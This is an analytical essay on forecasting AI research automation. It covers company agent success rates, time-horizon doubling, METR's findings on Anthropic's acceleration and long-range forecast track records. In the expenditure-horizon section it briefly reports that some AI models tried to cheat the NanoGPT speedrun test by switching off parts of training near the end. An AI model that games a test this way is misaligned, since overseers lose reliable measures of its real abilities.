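In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for its coding agents, which write and run code largely by themselves. The rates cover requests that research staff made from January to July, and an AI classifier judged the outcomes. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

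Some of these successes needed human help. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. In November, OpenAI published an update on how often agents finished tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them, and 25% of those for code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

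These differences matter because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that a change in those choices could explain part of the improvement. If half of the tasks are monitoring and half are code for running models, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to three-quarters of the tasks, the rate rises to about 66%, although the agents are no better at either job. Changes in delegation can also hide improvement, since researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems of the same length.

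### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converted the company data into 80% time horizons. OpenAI's was about 16 minutes, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Google's was about nine minutes. Google had released a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it gives no growth rate.

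For comparison, Naam predicted benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The predictions were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times the OpenAI figure, and roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times the Google figure. The AI 2027 scenario's curve was more than 100 times too high. Naam also found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either projection.

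The success rates in the table above allow a rough check. If each group of tasks counts as its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% reliability, AI's time horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about as fast as it did on benchmarks. Only the horizon at 80% reliability grew slowly. That horizon matches Naam's 16 minutes exactly, but this is partly luck, since the calculation here doesn't adjust for bad requests.

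The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks, which take two hours. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes and its doubling time less than five months. Worse results on long tasks would have lengthened the 80% horizon because they make the fitted curve steeper. METR found the same kind of distortion when it audited its own estimates.

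Naam had OpenAI's fuller chart to work from, so the finding of slow growth may be more reliable than this check. But June to October is only four months, and even a horizon that doubles every 4.5 months would not quite double in that time. A modest change in the tasks researchers delegate could hide such an increase. Success rates for tasks of 10 to 30 minutes, collected over a year or more, would be much better evidence.

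The flatter October curve could also be an early sign of the pattern Lifland expects, in which AI improves most on the longest tasks. At OpenAI, the odds of success rose 3.6-fold for tasks of four to eight hours and 2.9-fold for tasks of two to four hours. This fits his theory, but the difference would disappear if one of the success rates were 30% instead of 35%.

### How much of the gap is real

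METR based its task lengths on the times of people new to the code, and an expert in the field may work up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, a task it estimates at 16 minutes could take 160 minutes on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges this difference but points out that it is too small to explain the whole gap. Dividing the gap by ten still leaves AI about three times worse at OpenAI's real work than the benchmark predicts, and four times worse at Google's.

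The rest probably reflects the messiness of real work, where requests are vague and a program often cannot check the answer. METR used longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, partly to try to capture this.

A constant gap would change Lifland's forecast only slightly, because he had already allowed for one by raising his threshold from six months of real work to ten years on METR's scale, a factor of 20. Replacing 20 with Naam's 33 or 41 adds between 0.7 and one doubling, or three to five months at 4.5 months per doubling. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months on METR's scale allows for a much smaller gap. If the gap keeps widening, however, both forecasts are too early, and the error grows with the distance to the milestone.

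### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's staff studied a different quantity at Anthropic, the speed at which its models improve. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, they examined internal benchmark scores and measures of training efficiency and computing power, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They judged, in a report quoted by Zvi, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

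The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose growth rate rose 1.9-fold. hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. A statistical model puts benchmark difficulty and AI ability on one scale. Analysts then fit two joined straight lines to the scores over time, and the ratio of the slopes measures the acceleration.

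That ratio depends on which models and tests go into it. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and data from new internal models raised it to 1.9. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The tests vary too. abstatisticalconsulting noted in *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* that Anthropic scored one model on 11 evaluations after using 25 for earlier launches, and that the other models' scores then shifted slightly.

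Rodriguez, in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, considers Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Ord argued that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-time jump in ability. If the fitted line allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR tried other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and almost every version still showed progress about twice as fast as before. But those results could still include a one-time jump, so Ord's reading remains plausible.

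AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answered that METR had relied more on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Outsiders cannot assess this reply without the redacted parts of METR's report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group*, 2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

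Even full publication might not have settled the matter. According to the German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. METR also listed possible errors in both directions. The index covers easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the speedup, but its growth has sometimes understated AI's real-world effect.

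Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's estimate. In its August risk report, it estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in its later filing to go public that it had passed its own threshold of two years of progress in one year, based partly on the models it expected next.

### AI help or more spending

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI-assisted research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought they could not explain why it had lasted. The timing offers some support for METR's attribution, since the faster growth began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. That support is limited because METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

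The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano give more weight to those other causes. According to Naam, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they left open how much came from AI. Spending probably did speed up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026.

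The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. If Anthropic pays for more computing power to run Claude as a research assistant, an economist can count the money as an input while METR counts the result as AI help. METR ruled out growth in training compute, but that is only one of the inputs money can buy. The distinction still matters for a forecast because a company cannot increase its spending eightfold every year for long, whereas better AI could keep adding to research speed even on a steady budget.

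If METR's estimates are right, AI help accounts for 80% of the doubling in research pace, and other causes account for the rest. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast.

### The expenditure horizon

METR also tested how well AI can do research without people. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. Unlike a time horizon, this measure accounts for partial progress and the cost of running the AI and its experiments.

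The test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and the study, 82 successive improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of work for a 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considered this figure very uncertain.

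Six AI models then worked alone from an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work. That is a respectable result for an AI working alone, but its progress flattens quickly after that. At the same rate, people would achieve about 4% for $10,000, more than twice as much as the best AI. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the AI ideas usable, but most of them minor adjustments. Some models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

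METR tested only how well these models replace researchers, whereas Anthropic's staff mostly work together with Claude. METR also left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The short time horizons are therefore compatible with a large speedup at Anthropic.

### How short tasks can double the speed of research

A person can divide a long project into parts that AI handles well. Suppose a 16-hour project has 64 steps of 15 minutes each, and AI has an 80% chance of getting each step right. Its chance of getting every step right on its own is less than one in a million. But suppose a researcher spends three minutes checking each step and redoes the failures by hand. The average step then takes 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 minutes of human time instead of 15, so the project takes 6.4 hours, a speedup of 2.5 times. If the project also involves a 16-hour wait for experiments, the overall speedup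 drops to about 1.4 times.

The example assumes that checking is quick and reliable. According to TechRadar, work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

METR (2026) had raised this possibility in May, when it criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. In the simulations behind AI 2027, a large speedup occurs only at long horizons. With the corrected rule and Lifland's median inputs, AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast once the simulation is about 60% of the way to a superhuman coder. In an exponential run, the 80% horizon at that point is about 300 hours. Claude Mythos Preview's was three to four hours in April 2026. Even if the true acceleration at Anthropic is only 1.3-fold, the matching horizon in the simulation is about 16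 hours. AI therefore seems to speed up research at shorter horizons than it does in the simulations.

Measures of activity exaggerate AI's effect on productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive. Kwa has analysed why a large increase in code leads to a smaller increase in research when other work is the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instant would only double the pace of research.

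OpenAI's figures show a similar difference. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the industry's leading models. But most of the rise in agent use came after May 2026, so its full effect may not yet appear in the index.

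### What this means for milestones in real work

Lifland's underlying requirement for a superhuman coder is 80% success on six-month tasks at an AI company, which allows a projection without using METR's scale. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, or 11.9 doublings from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | AI 2027's starting rate | 2031 |
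| 7 months | METR's original long-run trend | 2033 |
| 19 months | Rough estimate from OpenAI's data, March to October 2026 | 2045 |

The first date is only a few months later than December 2030, the date that the same doubling time gives on METR's scale. The low starting point at OpenAI is therefore a weak reason to reject the benchmark forecast. Slow growth at 80% reliability would be a strong reason, but seven months of data are not enough to show that growth is slow.

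The automated coder, the newer milestone in the AI Futures Model, is defined by whether a company would rather give up all its human software engineers than give up AI coding. OpenAI gave 101 research employees a milder version of this choice. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

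Kokotajlo had assumed that engineers already worked twice as fast with AI. If his calculation instead starts from 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, and the part due to AI doubles every five months, an automated coder arrives around the end of 2028. The survey is a weak starting point because its questions concerned a hypothetical trade and research teams as a whole, not only coding. It is still closer to the milestone's definition than any task length is.

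A milestone that covers research also requires good judgement about what to try. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all of their ideas.

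## The record of older doubling laws and long-range forecasts

No forecast of automated coding has reached its predicted date yet, and the oldest model on METR's chart dates from 2019. Other quantities have doubled or halved steadily for decades, and researchers have tested how well someone could have forecast them. Older forecasts of explosive growth and of AI also have dates or inputs that people can now check.

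### Competing laws for the cost of a technology

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six formulas for predicting technology costs. It uses yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, with records covering 10 to 39 years. In the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, the cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A third formula uses the current year's production instead of the running total, and the other three combine these formulas or add a time lag.

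The researchers tested the formulas with a hindcast. For each past year, they fitted every formula to the data available up to then, predicted costs in all later years, and compared the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs. Unlike titotal's backcast, a hindcast runs forward from a past date and makes its predictions without later data.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. One formula, which combined time with total production, fitted the known data well but made large, erratic errors on later data. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting and dropped the formula from the comparison. Their result supports METR's decision to fit only two parameters to 11 models.

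Moore's and Wright's laws explain progress differently, so it is surprising that they forecast almost equally well. The reason is that production usually grows exponentially too. If cost is c and total production is x, with

c = c₀ × e^(−at) and x = x₀ × e^(gt)

then eliminating t gives

c = c₀ × (x/x₀)^(−a/g)

which is Wright's law. The two laws give different forecasts only when production stops growing at its usual rate. AI forecasters have the same difficulty in separating the effect of time from the effect of computing power.

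A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast was too high or too low, the other's was usually off in the same direction by a similar amount. Agreement between their forecasts therefore adds little confidence.

### How quickly forecast errors grow

An ordinary trend line, like METR's, treats each year's deviation from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated costs as a random walk with drift, in which deviations accumulate:

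yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. If the cost falls unusually far in one year, every later forecast starts from the lower level.

Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes and wants to predict the cost τ years ahead. The forecaster averages the past changes to estimate μ, then adds τ times that estimate to the latest value. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The estimate of μ has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying it by τ years raises this to K²τ²/m. The τ new shocks add another K²τ. Together they give

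variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table shows the typical error, which is the square root of this variance, as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead (τ) | 2 yearly steps of data | 6 yearly steps | 33 yearly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

With six yearly steps of data, a five-year forecast has about 2.8 times the error of a one-year forecast. When a forecast covers a longer period than the data, uncertainty about the rate contributes more to the error than new shocks do. If a forecaster uses only the last two years of data, this happens for any forecast more than two years ahead.

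Farmer and Lafond kept the 53 of 66 technologies whose improvement was statistically significant. They used six years of costs (five yearly changes) at a time to make every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. They explained the excess by autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Once they allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well.

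Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. This selection probably makes the method look more accurate than it would have been in practice. One of the 13 technologies they left out was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Experts also did badly in that case, and their forecasts of American nuclear costs were about a factor of three too low for several decades.

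Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors fell steadily as they increased the number of past yearly changes they used from 4 to 16, roughly as expected if each technology's underlying rate were constant. Some of the records contained clear structural breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make the trends useless. This is good evidence for METR's preference for the long-run trend in early 2025, although AI progress then turned out to be closer to the faster recent rate. That one exception does not overturn a result from 53 technologies, but those technologies also improved more slowly than AI horizons do.

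### Curves that reach infinity on a fixed date

The random walk assumes a constant average growth rate. Forecasters have also fitted curves whose growth rate keeps rising, and the best-known of these reaches infinity in November 2026.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

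where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is almost exactly a hyperbola, the superexponential curve with d = 0.5, and the population becomes infinite in late 2026. The data lay within about 7% of the curve on average. The authors proposed that people, unlike other animals, cooperate better as their numbers grow, so a larger population can grow faster.

Von Foerster and his coauthors chose Friday, November 13 as the exact day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. They did not expect an infinite population. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), their work actually implied that a centuries-old pattern of growth was about to end.

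The equation then held up out of sample for three decades. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that population began to fall below its predictions only around 1993. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026), found it more accurate than most demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. After that, its error grew quickly. It predicted 10.9 billion people for 2010, when there were about 7 billion, and 47 billion for the start of 2023, when there were about 8 billion.

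Checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem much earlier than checking the population. The equation requires growth to rise from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990, but the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen remarked that von Foerster's analysis was right just as it stopped being valid.

The good fit also did not show that von Foerster had identified the right cause. According to the demographer Dean Spears, population growth had accelerated mainly because fewer people, especially children, were dying. Death rates could not keep falling at the same pace indefinitely, so the acceleration had a limit, which the curve did not include.

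When Yakovenko refitted the population data, the hyperbola described growth only from about 1700 to 2000. Before then, population followed a slower curve, and growth became about four times as fast around 1693. Yakovenko added a parameter that turns the hyperbola's infinity into a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This curve fits the data up to 2023 well, but its peak may already be too low. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives a current population of around 8.3 billion. Part of the difference may arise because Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations figures DeGeurin cites.

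David Roodman's model of world output combines accelerating growth with random shocks. Growth in each period depends on the size of the economy and on a shock, and each shock affects all later growth, so the model gives a range of dates instead of one. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) describes a version in which output almost certainly becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman (2026) gives the same median.

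Roodman reports that most of the historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Only about a fifth should fall in that range if the model's probabilities are right. The model probably allows for too much randomness, or the estimates of ancient output are smoother than the real history was. Roodman also suggests that a model with more variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades. This weakness is important because the forecast starts from the present.

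Roodman does not take the infinity literally. It disappears if the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up, and explosive growth can then end in collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the steady growth of the past two centuries suggests. This conclusion is more defensible than the date because it does not depend on the curve continuing to infinity.

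### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published one of the most influential forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, then calculated when developers could afford it. She based the estimate on several biological comparisons, or anchors. One was the computing capacity of a human brain. Another was all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations, compared with about 10²³ for training GPT-3. She weighted the anchors and combined them.

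The forecast's median date was in the 2050s, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own estimate to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by Scott Alexander, explains which inputs were wrong, using a 2025 review by John Crox that compared them with later estimates from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly close. The largest error was in algorithms, which she expected to become 30% more efficient each year. Their efficiency actually rose by 200% a year, tripling annually.

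Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed slower progress in her model because narrow tests might exaggerate progress towards general AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

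According to Astral Codex Ten, AI had to cross about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. To show how much the error mattered, the table gives a simplified calculation of how long this takes at constant rates. Cotra's full model gives later dates.

| Growth in hardware use | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra expected | As Cotra expected | 3.6-fold | 22 |
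| Actual | As Cotra expected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| As Cotra expected | Actual | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Actual | Actual | 10.7-fold | 12 |

The anchors turned out to matter less, although they had drawn most of the criticism. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only one plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result.

The model also understated the uncertainty in its forecast. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median forecast. Another researcher, Marius Hobbhahn, had pointed out that it should have used distributions that change over time, rather than single values, for inputs such as algorithmic progress.

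Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model extended Cotra's by adding a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030, so correcting the inputs changed the date more than adding the feedback loop had. The corrections to AI 2027's model were smaller and moved its date later, which shows that mistakes in these models can make the forecast date either too early or too late.

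Strictly, neither forecast has failed yet, because AGI has not arrived and the 2050s are still ahead. Alexander, who also worked on AI 2027, compares Cotra's date with what people now expect. His case against the inputs is much stronger, because he can compare them with measurements of spending and algorithms that now exist. The corrected model's date of 2030 is only weak evidence that AGI will arrive then, since many people who now expect AGI around 2030 have used the same measurements.

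### Expert surveys and unscored forecasts

The dates given in surveys of AI researchers have moved just as sharply, though they do not depend on any one model. Sarma and colleagues compare surveys from 2022 and 2023. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, reducing the expected wait from 38 years to 24. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

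ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, which gave researchers a reason to revise their dates. But a change this large suggests that many were unsure of their earlier answers. The wording of a question can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the milestone is defined the same way.

Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, which they consider a stronger signal than a shift in one method alone. It is somewhat stronger, but the methods are not independent, because survey respondents, market traders and modellers all see the same new AI systems and read each other's forecasts. Farmer and Lafond list shared information and herding among the weaknesses of expert opinion.

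Only outcomes can show whether the newer dates are better, and the field has few resolved forecasts of this kind. Luke Muehlhauser looked for a longer record in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), which reviews forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but he found it hard to learn much from them. Forecasters had often worded their predictions too vaguely to score and had rarely given probabilities. There was usually no simple baseline for comparison either, so even a correct prediction might have been an easy one. The review therefore shows that nobody has a good measure of how often long-range forecasts are right, not that they are usually wrong.

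### Which cases resemble AI time horizons

The technology costs are the closest match to METR's straight line, because both are roughly exponential trends in a single measured quantity. Farmer and Lafond also tested forecasts made from a few years of data. But AI horizons grow faster than anything in their data. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest case, halved about every 10 months, while METR's long-run doubling time is seven months.

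Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger random shocks, and they fitted two curves to this relationship. Extending the curves to a seven-month doubling time gives a K between about 0.6 and 0.9. With six years of data, the error formula then gives an 80% interval roughly three and a half to five and a half years wide for METR's one-month milestone. METR's own interval was about two years wide because it left out future changes in the trend. The wider range is only a rough guide because it extrapolates a relationship found mostly in slower technologies. It also leaves out autocorrelation, which would widen the interval further.

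By the same calculation, a typical error for a forecast 14 months ahead would be a factor of two to three. METR's long-run trend was too low by a factor of about four for Claude Mythos Preview, a miss of between 1.3 and 2 standard deviations. This was a large error but not an extraordinary one by the standards of other fast-moving technologies.

The comparison is weaker on units of measurement. A kilowatt-hour of electricity was the same in 1980 and 2010, so its cost is easy to track. Farmer and Lafond warn that television sets are harder to track because their quality changed as well as their price. Time horizons have a similar problem, because METR has changed its tasks several times and an extra hour of task length does not always represent the same gain in ability. Some of the movement in METR's trend therefore comes from the measurement, but the cost formula would count it as a real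 shock.

AI 2027's superexponential curve looks more like von Foerster's equation. Both reach infinity at a fixed date, and both had a plausible reason for growth to feed on itself. Von Foerster had two thousand years of data, and his equation then worked for three more decades, a far longer record than any AI trend has. Unlike the number of people, a time horizon as METR defines it can become infinite, so the population case is not evidence against infinite horizons. But it is a reason to doubt that a curve can predict when they will arrive, even after years of accurate predictions.

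The AI Futures Model has more in common with biological anchors. Both estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires and how fast developers will get there, so one badly estimated rate can make either forecast wrong. The AI Futures Model draws many of its inputs from ranges, which avoids one of the faults Hobbhahn found. But a range helps only if it includes the true value, and Cotra got the input for algorithms wrong after looking closely at only one study.

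## How much weight a poorly fitting model deserves

Von Foerster's equation matched two thousand years of population data and then failed. AI 2027's exponential curve missed METR's early data badly, yet it came closer than METR's long-run trend to the results of the following year. How much a misfit should count against a forecast depends on its cause, and a reader can look for the cause in this order:

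1. Look for an error in the code.
2. Check whether the misfit lies where the data are weak.
3. Ask whether the modeller claims a structural break, and whether evidence from elsewhere supports it.
4. Compare the model with a simpler one on data that neither has used.
5. Set the model's weight, and leave some weight for the chance that every model is wrong.

The order matters because a modeller who starts with the third step can mistake a bug for a change in the trend.

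### Tracing the misfit

A good way to find coding errors is to run a model on a case where the answer is roughly known. AI must have had almost no effect on research speed in 2022, so a speedup factor of 0.6 pointed to a mistake regardless of how AI develops later. Once the modeller fixes a bug, the old misfit no longer counts against the model, but the discovery is a reason to expect more bugs. The forecasters found at least one more, in their published graph, well after titotal's critique.

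For the second step, a reader can remove the least reliable data points and score the model again. The reason for removing a point must not depend on which model fits it badly. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo discount the systems before GPT-3.5, partly because they think GPT-3's 80% horizon was essentially zero, whereas METR's data put it at 2 seconds. If they are right, the point should be dropped, because zero is infinitely far down a logarithmic chart and every curve would miss it.

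Some weak parts of the data are less obvious. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 2- to 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for an AI, so if a curve is off by one or two doublings in that range, the error corresponds to little real progress.

A claimed structural break is easier to believe if it has a date, a cause and visible effects in other data. Korenblit tested for one in METR's data by fitting two joined straight lines to AI ability over time, and found a bend in early 2024, after which the line was almost eight times as steep. Korenblit then weighted the bent line and a single straight line by how well they predicted left-out data. The bent line got 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win".

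The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index also changes in 2024, which makes the break more credible. In April 2025, the AI 2027 forecasters could point to a plausible cause but had little of this evidence. A break also doesn't justify the poor fit of their superexponential curve, because they gave no reason why acceleration would begin when their simulation did.

### How a wrong model can predict better

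The fourth step is necessary because a model can explain the past well and still predict badly. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, separates the two aims. A model built to explain should represent the real causes, while a model built to predict only has to come close on new data. The average squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

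Prediction error comes from noise, bias and variance. Noise is random variation in the new observation. Bias is error from giving the model the wrong form. Variance is how much the prediction would change if the modeller fitted the same model to a different sample. Leaving out a real effect adds bias but reduces variance, so a false model can predict better than the true one. According to Shmueli, this tends to happen when the data are noisy, the sample is small or the missing effect is weak. Sailors still found Ptolemy's astronomy useful for navigation long after scientists had shown it to be false.

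METR's data come close to meeting these conditions. Suppose the true number of doublings follows a + bt + At², where A is the upward bend and t is time in years. If 11 measurements are spread evenly over six years and each has an independent error of half a doubling, the standard error of A is about 0.047. A straight line predicts better, on average, if the true A is smaller than 0.047. titotal's fitted value was 0.1, which favours the bent curve. But if the errors were a full doubling each, the standard error would be about 0.095, and neither model would have much advantage.

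The fairest held-out data for AI 2027 are the models released after the forecast. They fit its 4.5-month doubling time better than METR's seven months, but they barely test the rest of the simulation, such as AI's effect on research speed, which had hardly begun to matter when those models were released.

### Bayes' rule for two curves

Bayes' rule combines what a forecaster believed before seeing the data with how well each curve predicts the data:

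posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more plausible the first curve seemed than the second before considering the data. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observed data are if the first curve is right than if the second is.

The numbers in this example are invented. Across 11 points, curve A has a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss) of 0.5 doublings, and curve B has one of 0.8. This means A is typically off by a factor of 1.4 and B by a factor of 1.7. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, which roughly matches METR's statement that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction.

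If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, then

likelihood ratio = exp(N × (r_B² − r_A²) / (2σ²))

where N is the number of points, r_A and r_B are the two misses and σ is the noise. With these numbers,

exp(11 × (0.64 − 0.25) / 0.5) = exp(8.58) ≈ 5,300

The data favour curve A by about 5,000 to 1, even though the two curves would look similar on a chart.

But METR's errors are not independent, because the models it tests attempt many of the same tasks. If shared errors leave only three points' worth of independent information, the exponent falls to 2.34 and the ratio to about 10 to 1. For N equally correlated errors, a common formula gives the effective number of points as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), so a correlation ρ of only 0.27 reduces 11 points to three. Larger errors also lower the ratio. With independent noise of one full doubling, 11 points favour A by only about 9 to 1.

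The next table shows how the prior odds change the answer.

| Prior odds for curve B over curve A | Final probability of B, 11 independent points | Final probability of B, 3 effective points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.02% | 9% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.08% | 28% |
| 20 to 1 | 0.4% | 66% |

None of these priors is strong enough to outweigh curve B's poor fit if the errors are independent, but if there are only three effective points, someone with strong outside reasons for B can reasonably keep believing it. Much of the dispute about backcasts is over how many effective points to assume and which prior to use. Lifland and Kokotajlo think the data are weak and the theory fairly good, while titotal sees little theoretical support and therefore has no reason to start with odds in the curve's favour.

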